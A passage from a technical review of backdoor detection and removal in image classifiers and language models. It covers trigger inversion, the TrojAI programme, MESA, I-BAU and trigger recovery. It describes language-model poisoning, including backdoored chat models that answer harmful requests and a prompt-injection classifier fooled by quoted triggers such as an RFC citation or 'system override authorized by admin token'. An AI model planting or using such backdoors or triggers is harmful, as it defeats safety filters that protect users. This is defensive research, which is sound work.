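| Game-playing agents, two rounds, 2023 | – | 1.00 / 0.06–0.11 | – |
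| Android apps, November 2023 | – | 0.99 / 0.29 | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | 0.71 / 0.65 | – |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 / 0.32 | 1.00 / 0.28 | – |

Some of the best scores are weak evidence of how well trigger inversion works. SRI's method for game-playing agents measures how sensitive the agent's decisions are to its observations, and Reese and colleagues state that it does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger. The methods they describe for language models look for the attacker's output or for memorised text. For images, where the teams did search for triggers, the best AUC in each round was between 0.86 and 0.93.

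These 17 rounds are not a random sample of the programme either, because the results come from trigger inversion efforts that reached acceptable scores. Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion did so in more than half of all rounds.

An AUC of 0.91 can still mean many false alarms. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, and the defender sets the threshold so that the detector misses backdoored models at the same rate as it flags clean ones. That rate is then about 17%. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, the detector flags about 8 of them, along with about 170 clean models. Backdoors were much more common in the September 2022 training set, where half of the 288 networks had one.

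Reese and colleagues list several limits of trigger inversion. It assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, at least in the network's features. It needs a lot of computation and careful tuning, and it can work poorly when several triggers share a target class or when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

Attackers can also make the search harder. In object detectors, which find and label several things in one image, an attacker can train the network to ignore patches that are similar to the trigger but not the same. The Purdue team reports that its search then often recovers patterns with an ASR of only 50% to 70%. Patches computed for clean detectors can also exceed 50%. Because ASR alone doesn't clearly separate backdoored detectors from clean ones, the team's scanner, ODSCAN, also uses the network's confidence about each object.

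### Natural triggers in clean models

A clean network can respond to a pattern that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to associate cows with grass because its training photographs nearly always showed them together. Someone could exploit this shortcut much like a backdoor, and a trigger search can find it.

The Purdue team developed Ex-Ray to recognise such natural triggers. For example, in a clean network that distinguishes horses from zebras, Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values can be swapped between the two classes to make the network mistake each animal for the other. These neurons probably respond to stripes. If a recovered trigger that makes the network classify horses as zebras works mostly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. The team reports that this improved the overall accuracy of Neural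 Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner, ABS, by 17% to 41%.

An attacker could evade this test by choosing stripes as the trigger. Ex-Ray would classify a planted trigger as natural if it used the same features that distinguish the two classes.

To estimate how common the problem was, the programme's evaluators took every team's best submission in each of the first twelve rounds and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three.

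The evaluators call these models candidates for natural vulnerabilities, but the count alone does not show that they have any. Some of the submitted detectors examine the weights without searching for triggers, and several teams could misjudge a model for the same reason, unrelated to any vulnerability. In some rounds, about half of the candidates had been trained on a single dataset, which may have been unlike the data that the teams used to build their detectors.

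The candidates also tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately altered inputs correctly. This is surprising, because the Purdue team found that natural triggers were most common in networks without adversarial training, such as those in the second round. Only 2 of the 72 clean models in that round were candidates. The two findings may be compatible, because the evaluators counted each team's best submission, and the teams may have learned to dismiss natural triggers by the time they made it. Adversarial training may also make clean models harder to judge for some other reason. The evaluators warn that the pattern did not hold in every round and that they had not established a cause.

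### What a varied set of triggers adds

Wang and colleagues' results on two Trojan Attack networks support the view of Abad and colleagues that any activating pattern is enough for detection. The outlier test flagged both networks, although the recovered patterns looked nothing like the original triggers. The recovered patterns were also much smaller, which helped because the test detects small patterns.

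Abad and colleagues did not test a detector, however. Their argument requires the defender to know that a pattern works through the backdoor rather than an ordinary adversarial weakness, and their check for this relies on the original trigger.

Recovering the whole distribution adds little to the yes-or-no verdict when a single search reliably finds a working pattern, but it could help when the search is unreliable. If one search finds a working pattern 40% of the time, ten independent searches have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. A generator that covers several clusters could have the same benefit.

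But variety only helps if the search space contains triggers that work. SRI studied networks that answer questions about images and have a backdoor that activates only when a certain patch is in the image and a certain word is in the question. A generator of image patches would miss this backdoor, however varied the patches. SRI's method, TIJO, searches for the patch and the word together, and raised the detection AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

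More candidates also mean more false alarms. Suppose each search on a clean class has a 1% chance of finding a natural trigger. With one search for each of ten classes, the chance of a false alarm is about 10%. With ten independent searches per class, it is about 63%. A defender who judges each class by its best pattern therefore needs a stricter threshold as the number of candidates grows.

With the full distribution, a defender could instead measure how much of trigger space works. A planted trigger that the network has generalised may occupy a larger region than natural triggers do. MESA's average ASR reflects this difference only indirectly, because the generator can concentrate on a small region. Comparing the volumes of the level sets in clean and backdoored networks would test whether the regions differ in size, but Qiao and colleagues did not do this. An attacker could also shrink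 the region by training the network to reject patches similar to the trigger.

There is less reason to recover a distribution when several backdoors share a target class. Finding any one of Wang and colleagues' nine white squares was enough to identify their shared target class. A varied set of recovered triggers could show that there are several, which matters for removing them. But the number of clusters would be an unreliable guide to how many triggers were planted, because a single checkerboard trigger produced two clusters.

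Combining different methods provides the clearest evidence that variety improves detection. For the third TrojAI round, evaluators trained a classifier on the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams. Its cross-entropy on held-out models was 0.148. Classifiers restricted to one team's detectors averaged between 0.08 and 0.23 higher. A classifier using five detectors chosen from all three teams did almost as well, with 0.149.

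### The cost of scanning every class

Qiao and colleagues trained each generator for 50 passes through the search images and each single pattern for 5. A full scan of a CIFAR-10 model therefore takes 500 passes with generators and 50 with single patterns. They report no running times, but the difference may be more than tenfold because a generator pass also has to train the statistics network. With the compute needed to train one generator, a defender could run at least ten separate searches for single patterns, which might find the backdoor just as reliably.

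Computing time grows with the number of classes. Neural Cleanse needed 5.2 hours for the face recogniser with 1,283 classes, so generators would need more than two days if they took ten times as long. A search for triggers that act on only one source class has to cover 90 pairs of classes for a model with ten classes, and about 1.6 million for one with 1,283. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce this greatly, but they did not evaluate one.

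Ending the search early for most classes saves time. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of classes by mask size settles after about ten steps of the search. They then completed the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks at that point and for another 100 chosen at random, which they needed to estimate the typical mask size. This reduced the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and the number of false alarms from 23 to 9, while the true target's index stayed almost the same, at 3.92 instead of 3.91.

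Stopping early can discard the right class, though. In one TrojAI network, the pattern for the true target stayed larger than those for many other classes until the fifth round of optimisation. To reduce this risk, K-Arm, the Purdue team's scanner, works on one class at a time. It chooses the next class partly by how quickly its pattern is shrinking and partly at random, so a class whose pattern shrinks slowly at first can still be chosen. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class in full.

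MESA could also scan with single patterns first, then train generators only for the classes that this scan flags. Qiao and colleagues already train additional generators only for flagged classes, but their first scan uses a generator for every class. With one suspicious CIFAR-10 class and three thresholds, their procedure takes 650 passes, while starting with single patterns would take 200. However, a class that the single-pattern scan misses would never get a generator.

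## Removing the backdoor with sampled triggers

Once a defender has flagged a class, they can sample triggers for unlearning from MESA's generators for that class. Qiao and colleagues use these samples to try to weaken all working triggers, including the attacker's original.

### The retraining loss

Let *S* be the defender's clean images and *G* a trained generator. The defender adjusts the weights of the network *P* to minimise

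$$
\text{loss}=\operatorname*{mean}_{z}\sum_{(m,y)\in S}
\begin{cases}
L\big(P(\text{Apply}(m,G(z))),\,y\big) & \text{with probability } r\\
L\big(P(m),\,y\big) & \text{with probability } 1-r
\end{cases}
$$

This is the attacker's loss with a generated patch *G*(*z*) in place of the attacker's patch and the correct label *y* in place of the target class. The loss averages over the noise *z*, so the network has to classify correctly under many patches instead of one.

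Each training step takes 128 clean images and stamps about one of them, since *r* is 1%. Over ten passes through 8,000 images, this gives about 800 stamped images, compared with about 5,000 during the attack. Qiao and colleagues observed no loss of accuracy on clean images.

The four-pixel detector described earlier shows why the choice of patch matters. It multiplies the pixels by 1, −1, 1 and −1 and outputs "aeroplane" if the sum is above 2. A defender might recover only the patch (1, −1, 0.1, 0), which has a sum of 2.1. Retraining can disable this patch by shrinking the first two weights to 0.9 and −0.9, which lowers the sum to 1.9. The original trigger, (0.6, −0.6, 0.6, −0.6), then has a sum of 2.28 and still works.

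If the defender had recovered (1, −1, 1, −1) instead, retraining would have had to cut the weights to less than half their total size, and no patch could then reach 2. So retraining on a single pattern can work very well or badly, depending on which pattern the search returns. A varied sample is more likely to include a patch that forces the larger correction.

### Results on the 51 networks

Before retraining, the original triggers had ASRs between 92.3% and 99.8%. After Qiao and colleagues retrained the networks on patches from the generator with *β* = 0.9, the average fell to 3.4% and the highest was 5.9%. Retraining with the generator for 0.5 or 0.8, or with the mixture of all three, also reduced the ASR to below 9.1% on every network. In tests with randomly coloured triggers, the average was slightly lower, at about 2%.

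Retraining on the original trigger, which a real defender could not do, left an average ASR of 2.4%. This is probably a little higher than a clean network's ASR. The initial network misclassified 5% of test images, so if its errors were spread evenly, it would label about 0.6% of non-aeroplane images as aeroplanes.

For comparison, Qiao and colleagues recovered ten single patterns from each network and retrained on each pattern separately. This worked about as well as the generators for some triggers, but for others the results varied widely from run to run. The attack success rate after retraining ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. The recovered patterns often looked little like the original triggers, which Qiao and colleagues suggest is why some runs failed.

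### Weaknesses of the comparison

The single-pattern search is a simplified version of Neural Cleanse. It is given the patch size of 3×3 pixels, so it needs no mask and adjusts the 27 colour values directly. Neural Cleanse also has to find the size, so it might do worse on these networks. Using the same patch size and stamping rule for the single-pattern search and the sampling method makes it easier to compare one pattern with many.

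However, the single-pattern search minimises the cross-entropy, so it keeps moving towards stronger patterns, while MESA's loss does not reward extra strength above the threshold. Some of MESA's advantage may therefore come from the threshold rather than from the variety of its patches. A single-pattern search with MESA's hinge loss would separate the two effects.

The worst cases also come from different numbers of runs. The highest of 510 runs was 51.4%, whereas 5.9% appears to be the highest of only 51, since Qiao and colleagues describe no repeated runs for the generators. More runs give more chances of a bad result, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the single-pattern results varied widely on the harder triggers.

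Qiao and colleagues also needed the original trigger to identify *β* = 0.9 as the best threshold. They recommend the mixture for real attacks, where the defender cannot make this comparison. The choice matters little here, since the results for the mixture and the other thresholds also stayed below 9.1%.

More importantly, they never retrained a network on all ten recovered patterns together, although ten searches take no more passes than training one generator. The mixture also supplied only ten triggers, apparently one for each pass of retraining, and these brought every network below 9.1%. Ten patterns can therefore be enough if they are sufficiently varied.

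Whether ten separate searches would find varied enough patterns depends on where the searches end. If only 5% of searches end in the group of patterns that contains the original trigger, ten independent searches will all miss that group about 60% of the time. A generator can also miss a small group, so only an experiment could show which approach works better.

### Attacks on repaired networks

Qiao and colleagues tested their repaired networks only with the original triggers. Abad and colleagues used their guided search, which alters each image separately, to look for other triggers that still worked after a repair. They did not test MESA.

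They tried two repair methods that do not need a recovered trigger. BAN, published in 2024, searches for the most harmful disturbance to the network's neurons and trains the network to classify images correctly despite it. The idea is that such disturbances make backdoor neurons push images towards the target class, while ordinary neurons only become less accurate. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the backdoored network to give weight to the same parts of an image as a clean "teacher" network.

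The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 after each repair. Abad and colleagues treat about 10% as chance.

| Planted backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Guided search after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Guided search after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

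Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs suppress the original trigger but leave the backdoor in place. The original triggers' success rates are close to chance in most rows. But the high rates for the guided search could also come from ordinary adversarial examples. The experiments can't rule this out because they include no clean network for comparison.

It is also unclear how much the search could change each image after a repair. The main text gives a limit of 32/255 per colour value for the guided search, while the appendix gives a default of 8/255. At 32/255, the search had succeeded on 92% to 100% of images before the repairs, so the repairs made it somewhat less effective.

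If the limit was 8/255, the Input-Aware result would be hard to explain as a leftover backdoor. Before any repair, a plain targeted attack with that limit reached the target class on only 22% of images, whereas the guided search reached it on 74% and 85% after the repairs. The repairs would then seem to have created most of the weakness.

In the NAD test, Abad and colleagues also trained the teacher on the full unpoisoned dataset, which a real defender would not have. A defender with such a teacher could use it instead of the backdoored network.

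### Retraining on alternative triggers

Abad and colleagues also tried unlearning. They trained each network for five more passes, with triggers on 10% of the images and correct labels on all of them. Unlearning with the original trigger reduced its ASR to near chance in most cases, but not for Input-Aware. The alternative triggers computed beforehand often still worked, and a new search on the retrained network also found strong ones.

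They then retrained on the alternative triggers instead, tested those triggers again and searched for new ones. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. The second column is the success rate of a plain targeted attack before retraining, as an approximate starting point.

| Planted backdoor | Plain attack before retraining | Same alternative triggers after retraining | New guided search |
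|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 98.2% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| Blend | 97.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| WaNet | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Input-Aware | 22.3% | 17.8% | 10.4% |

Abad and colleagues explain that suppressing one alternative trigger leaves the rest of the backdoor region intact, so the search can find another. But the retraining did not even suppress the triggers it used. They describe Input-Aware as a partial exception because its rate fell near chance, but the plain attack had reached only 22.3% to begin with. The retraining also seems to have had almost no effect on TinyImageNet, where the rate for a fixed patch was 34.5% before retraining and 36.5% after.

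One possible reason is that every image had its own altered pixels, so correcting the network on one image did little to correct it on the next. The same five passes could remove most of the original triggers, which suggests that the amount of training was not the main problem. An ordinary defence against adversarial examples computes new changes throughout training, as the network's weaknesses change, whereas Abad and colleagues describe computing their triggers once, before retraining.

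### Why both results can be true

Qiao and colleagues test whether the attacker's own patch still works by stamping the same 27 numbers on every image. Abad and colleagues instead compute a different small change for each image, which can alter all 3,072 of its numbers. Even if the original patch fails on 97% of images, the network could still have a weakness that the second method finds on nearly all of them.

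The changes that Abad and colleagues compute also pose a different practical threat from a fixed patch, because they require digital access to each image and to the network's weights. An attacker with this access may be able to fool a clean network as well, so a defender needs to know whether the repaired network is easier to fool than a clean one.

Neither study tests whether other fixed patches still work after retraining on a distribution. Qiao and colleagues could have tested this by measuring the ASR of generated patches that were not used in retraining, or by running MESA again on the repaired networks. If the new generators found no patches with a high ASR for class 0, the original trigger's low ASR would be much better evidence that the repair had removed the backdoor.

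### Training against the worst trigger

A small group of triggers can survive retraining on a generator's patches with little effect on the average ASR. Suppose 1% of the patches belong to an isolated group that includes the attacker's original. About 8 of the 800 stamped images will show a patch from this group. If the triggers in this group still work every time after retraining and all the others fail, the average ASR of the generated patches is only 1%, even though the attacker can still use the original patch.

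Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, train against the worst trigger instead. Their method, called I-BAU, solves

$$
\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert u\rVert\le C}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{(m,y)\in S}L\big(P_\theta(m+u),\,y\big)
$$

where *θ* stands for the network's weights and *u* is a change that the method adds to every image. The inner search looks for the single *u*, up to size *C*, that does the most damage to correct classification. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage, and the method then searches again.

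Any wrong label counts as a success in the search, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class or repeat the search for each class. Zeng and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse followed by unlearning as a special case that solves the search and unlearning problems separately, without searching again after the network changes.

In the four-pixel example, the worst patch is (1, −1, 1, −1), and training against it also disables every other patch. If the network had a second detector for the inverse pattern, the next search could find that pattern. This method works only if each search finds the worst trigger, which is not guaranteed. A local search can keep missing an isolated group of triggers, just as a generator can.

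Simply alternating between the two steps was unreliable. When Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times with a standard method for finding *u*, the ASR fell slowly and erratically. Their own method also estimates how *u* would shift as the weights change, and corrects each update for this shift. The correction would be zero at an exact maximum inside the size limit, so it helps only because the search for *u* stops early.

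Their experiments used a small VGG network, 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and a poison rate of 20%. They compared I-BAU with six other defences, including Neural Cleanse with its usual mask search and DeepInspect's trigger generator, but not MESA. The table gives the ASR of the planted triggers, and chance is about 10%.

| Planted backdoor | No defence | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
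| White square | 98.3% | 8.8% | 48.5% | 12.3% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 99.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 100.0% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 34.0% | 52.6% | 13.0% |
| Smooth, a faint pattern over the whole image | 99.2% | 46.9% | 61.8% | 18.3% |
| White square, each class sent to the next | 85.0% | 82.9% | 56.4% | 10.5% |

A single recovered pattern was enough for the first three attacks, so the bad runs Qiao and colleagues saw are not typical of every patch backdoor. Neural Cleanse did much worse on the two patterns covering the whole image. It also failed when every class was a target, because it looks for a few unusual classes. DeepInspect often did worse than Neural Cleanse, which fits the concern that a generator with no reward for variety may cover few triggers.

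I-BAU also needed less data and time. With only 100 clean images, it reduced the ASR of the watermark trigger to 4.0%, while Neural Cleanse left it at 99.9%. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. I-BAU took about 7 seconds on average to bring the ASR below 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

I-BAU reduced accuracy more when the attack was harder. Against seven triggers, each with its own target class, it cut the average ASR from 98.4% to 13.0%, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 77.4%. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues also report I-BAU's results when its accuracy had dropped to about that of the most effective rival defense. They identified that rival by its ASR on the planted trigger, which a real defender could not measure.

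Zeng and colleagues also give a reason why unlearning a shared trigger may be easier than unlearning separate changes to each image. For linear classifiers, they prove a bound on how often a shared change fools the classifier on new images. In the bound for separate changes, one term is larger by a factor equal to the square root of the number of input values, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. This is consistent with the failure of retraining on alternative triggers, although the networks in that experiment were not linear.

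A defender could combine averaging with worst-case training by drawing many patches from MESA's generators at each step, measuring how well each one works and retraining on the strongest few. This would limit the search to small patches and spend less effort on triggers the network has already unlearned.

### Matching clean and triggered predictions

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, also average over a distribution of triggers, but for text classifiers. Their method takes that distribution as an input rather than recovering it from the model. In the experiments, they estimated it from the training data. They used a clustering method called CUBE to flag texts that were probably poisoned, then extracted the words, phrases or sentence structures that were unusually common in them.

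A defender who receives only a finished model could not do this. The result also depends on how well CUBE finds the poisoned texts, which Chapagain and colleagues did not measure separately.

Their loss compares each clean text with a copy that contains a sampled trigger. Let *p* and *q* be the class probabilities for the two versions, and *a* and *a*<sub>x</sub> their internal representations. The loss is

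$$
L_{\text{clean}}
+\operatorname{mean}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)\big]
+0.1\operatorname{mean}\big[1-\cos(a,a_x)\big]
+0.05\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2
$$

The first term is the usual loss on clean texts. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same, to penalise any change that the trigger makes to the prediction. The third does the same for the internal representations. The last keeps the weights close to their starting values *θ*<sub>0</sub>.

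Chapagain and colleagues designed this method as an alternative to gradient ascent, which trains the network to give the target class a lower probability on triggered inputs. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (2026) reports that plain gradient ascent moves the trigger's effect to other classes instead of removing it.

For example, suppose a network gives a patched cat a probability of 90% for aeroplane, 6% for dog and 4% for cat. Gradient ascent lowers the aeroplane score and raises every other score in proportion to its current probability. The dog score therefore rises faster than the cat score, and the network may classify the patched cat as a dog. The ASR for aeroplanes would be zero, but the trigger would still cause an error.

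The retraining loss of Qiao and colleagues avoids this incentive because it rewards the correct label. But their ASR counts only images that the network assigns to class 0, so it would miss patched images assigned to another wrong class. Accuracy on patched images would reveal these errors.

Chapagain and colleagues measured accuracy on triggered texts and compared it with that of a model trained from scratch on clean data. By this measure, their method did better than the strongest rival in 30 of the 45 combinations of five models, three datasets and three attacks.

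The two measures can rank methods very differently. One test used LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, to classify film reviews, with a rare sentence structure as the trigger. The new method came within 0.4 percentage points of the clean model's accuracy on triggered texts, while the best rival was 12.1 points away. Yet with the new method, the model still assigned 20.0% of triggered texts from the other class to the target class, compared with 6.0% with the rival.

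Removal was much less complete in some other cases. With the same kind of trigger, Mistral, another language model, still assigned 69.1% of triggered news articles from other classes to the target class, down from 99.8%. Chapagain and colleagues say their method isn't guaranteed to work for every possible trigger, because it trains only on the available trigger distribution. MESA could obtain that distribution from the model itself for image classifiers, but Chapagain and colleagues leave other kinds of data to future work.

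## Trigger recovery in language models

The unlearning method of Chapagain and colleagues needs a distribution of text triggers, but MESA produces only patches. Several methods recover triggers from language models, but most return one phrase or a short list.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts about 30,000 possible tokens for each position in a trigger, which gives 27 trillion three-token phrases. The 10<sup>65</sup> possible 3×3 colour patches far outnumber these, and they outnumber even the possible 14-token phrases.

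The greater difficulty is that tokens are discrete. A search can improve an image patch in many small steps, because a slight change to a pixel's color usually has little effect on how well the patch works. But replacing even one token can change the meaning of a phrase or stop the trigger from working. The defender also has to guess the trigger's length, because a search among three-token phrases cannot return a five-token one.

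Some words also affect the output of a clean model. Li, Yang and colleagues give the example of "magnificent", which pushes a film review towards the label "positive". A search for text triggers has to exclude such words, much as a search for patches has to exclude natural features of the target class.

Text triggers can be more complex than a fixed phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that need several trigger tokens in different parts of the prompt, and others that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. The range of possible targets is also larger. A defender can repeat the search for each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but not for every text a chat model can produce.

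### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

The 2023 edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge removed this last difficulty by giving participants the attacker's outputs. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and its results. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in Pythia, an openly available language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Participants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Their methods could use at most two days of computing on an A100 graphics processor.

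The organisers scored each entry in two ways. For target string *i*, let *W*<sub>i</sub> be the planted triggers and *X*<sub>i</sub> the phrases a team submitted. Let *T*<sub>i</sub> be the target string and *O*<sub>i</sub> the text that the model produces after a submitted phrase. The scores are

$$
\text{recall}_i=\operatorname*{mean}_{w\in W_i}\;\max_{x\in X_i}\,\text{BLEU}(x,w),\qquad
\text{REASR}=\operatorname*{mean}_i\,\text{BLEU}(O_i,T_i)
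$$

BLEU scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1 by counting the runs of up to four tokens they share. Recall therefore measures how closely the submitted phrases match the planted triggers, and REASR (reverse-engineered attack success rate) measures whether the submitted phrases work. Because partial matches raise recall, a recall of 0.17 does not mean that a team found 17% of the triggers. Recall also gives no credit for working phrases the organisers did not plant, so it does not measure coverage of the level set.

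The table gives results for five published search methods and the winning entry, all on the smaller of the two competition models, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adapts gradient search to tokens. At each position in the current phrase, it uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most. It then runs the model on a random selection of these swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. It tests the swaps on the model because the gradient estimates are based on tiny changes and can be wrong when a whole token is replaced.

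Most teams found phrases that worked almost every time, but nobody recovered the planted triggers well. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences similar in style to the published triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 through accidental matches. Maloyan's later thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), puts this baseline at about 0.14. The winning entry was therefore at most slightly better than random sentences, and the five published methods were worse. Their recall may be low because such searches often produce strings of unrelated tokens, which share few sequences with ordinary sentences.

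### Unintended triggers

Maloyan and colleagues use the term "unintended triggers" for phrases that produce the target string although nobody planted them. They tried several loss functions meant to favour planted triggers over unintended ones, but none succeeded. In the practice models, the planted triggers were not local optima, so a search that started from one easily found a better phrase nearby. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models, where improving on a planted trigger took more steps but was still often possible.

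Qiao and colleagues similarly found that many patches recovered from image classifiers had a higher attack success rate than the planted one. A search that rewards only effectiveness can therefore favor other triggers over the attacker's. Even a complete list of working phrases would not show which one the attacker used. To identify it, the defender would need other evidence, such as knowledge of how attackers write triggers or traces of the training data in the model.

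It is also unclear how many of the unintended triggers depended on the backdoors. A long enough search can often find an input that makes a clean language model produce a chosen text, so answering this would require running the same searches on a model without planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues report no such comparison. They found that a planted trigger for one target was a good starting point for finding a trigger for another, even when the two had nothing obvious in common. This suggests that the planted triggers share some mechanism in the model, but showing it would require a comparison with other starting phrases.

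Maloyan attributes the gap between the two scores to the rapid growth in the number of possible phrases, and suspects that the gap widens in larger models. Real defenders would have a harder task than the participants because they would have neither the target strings nor any example triggers.

### How backdoored language models generalise

More recent experiments start from a known trigger and test which other phrases also activate the backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle planted backdoors in LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes that adapt a language model to a new task. The adapters made a 1.5-billion-parameter model classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document, made the model classify any prompt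 as harmless.

Lelle then tested 42 prefixes in ten categories. The table gives the average ASR for seven of them, for each number of poisoned examples Lelle added to the 546 clean ones.

| Prefix | 15 poisoned | 25 poisoned | 50 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Original with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20% | 98% | 100% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 16% | 92% | 96% |
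| An RFC without a section number | 11% | 81% | 90% |
| Another authority, such as ISO, with a section number | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Almost any mention of an RFC activated the backdoor, but other citations with the same structure rarely did. An adapter trained without poisoned examples had an attack success rate of 0% in every category, so these phrases work because of the backdoor. The attacker can change the RFC number freely, so there are many working triggers, but they follow a narrow template.

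This template was hard to predict. When Lelle used the same trigger on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the backdoor responded to the word "per" instead of "RFC". Prefixes that began with a lowercase "per" had an average ASR of 90%, compared with 5% for the others. With a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the first model learned to respond to a combination of several tokens. The backdoor still activated when the verb or ending changed, but not when the capitalization did, and no other category of prefix activated it.

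A defender can also use such a list of prefixes to detect poisoned adapters, by flagging any adapter where one prefix has a much higher ASR than the average. On 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters, this method separated the two groups perfectly when the list included any RFC reference, even without the original trigger. Without any RFC references, it detected 25 of the 30 at a threshold that flagged no clean adapters. It failed on the "system override" trigger when the list contained nothing similar. Four clean adapters are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

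In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of the original triggers as alternative triggers in two chat models with 7 billion parameters each. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. In the Llama model, "BadMagic" worked on 70% of 50 requests, "BadMag" on 66% and "gic" on 32%. In the Qwen model, the same three phrases worked on 50%, 38% and 6%.

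Li, Han and colleagues conclude that a trigger's exact wording has little influence on its effect. The Qwen model's results do not fit this conclusion well, since fragments of "BadMagic" worked from 6% to 48% of the time, depending on the fragment. For the Llama model, every fragment of every trigger worked at least 30% of the time. But the comparison includes no rate for the same requests without a trigger, and training on harmful answers may have made the Llama model less likely to refuse in general. The Qwen model's 6% rate for "gic" suggests that it still refused most requests without a working trigger, so its higher rates are better evidence that fragments can activate the backdoor.

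### Building a trigger token by token

If parts of a trigger also work, a defender can build up the whole trigger one token at a time. Li, Yang and colleagues do this for language models that choose between a fixed set of answers. For a suspected target class *c*, they give each candidate phrase *x* the score

$$
\operatorname*{mean}_{m:\,y\neq c}\big[P_y(m,x)-P_c(m,x)\big]+\lambda\operatorname*{mean}_{m:\,y=c}\cos(a_x,a_m)
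$$

where lower is better. The first term compares the probabilities of the correct class *y* and the target class when the phrase is added to a text *m*. It is low if the phrase makes the model confident in the wrong answer. The second term compares the model's internal representation of the phrase, *a*<sub>x</sub>, with its representations of ordinary texts from the target class. This penalises words such as "magnificent", which favour the target class because of their meaning.

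The search scores every token, except those with an obvious link to one of the classes, and keeps the best 20. It then adds a second token to each of these in every order, keeps the best 20 again, and does the same for a third token. With a vocabulary of 30,000, it scores about 5 million candidates, whereas an exhaustive search would score 27 trillion.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested the search on ten small models that classified film reviews. Five were clean and five had a backdoor triggered by "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" was among the top five in all five backdoored models. The full phrase ranked first in one model, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". These may be alternative triggers, although Li, Yang and colleagues do not report their ASRs. In another model, the full phrase ranked second, behind "Overall some treat", which could be an unintended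 trigger, or the model could associate "treat" with good reviews.

The backdoored models could also be separated from the clean ones, but Li, Yang and colleagues chose the boundary between them after seeing the results. The method would probably fail against a trigger whose tokens only work together, because no single token would improve the score and so lead the search to keep it.

Li, Han and colleagues search for triggers in chat models without knowing the target output. They start with three exclamation marks in front of a harmful request and swap tokens as in GCG. Their loss is lower when a phrase makes the model's output probabilities for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. They chose this loss because they found that triggers have a similar effect on the model's internal representations. After each round, they test the current phrase and add it to a list if it works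 often enough.

This produces several triggers, but successive phrases differ by at most one token, so the list may be less varied than it looks. Other researchers designed GCG to make ordinary chat models answer harmful requests, so some phrases may be unrelated to the backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues use the list to find and weaken neurons that respond to triggers. They report that this cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms while changing only 0.1% of the neurons.

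### Extracting triggers from memorised training data

Microsoft researchers use a different kind of evidence, which could distinguish a planted trigger from an unintended one. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

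1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
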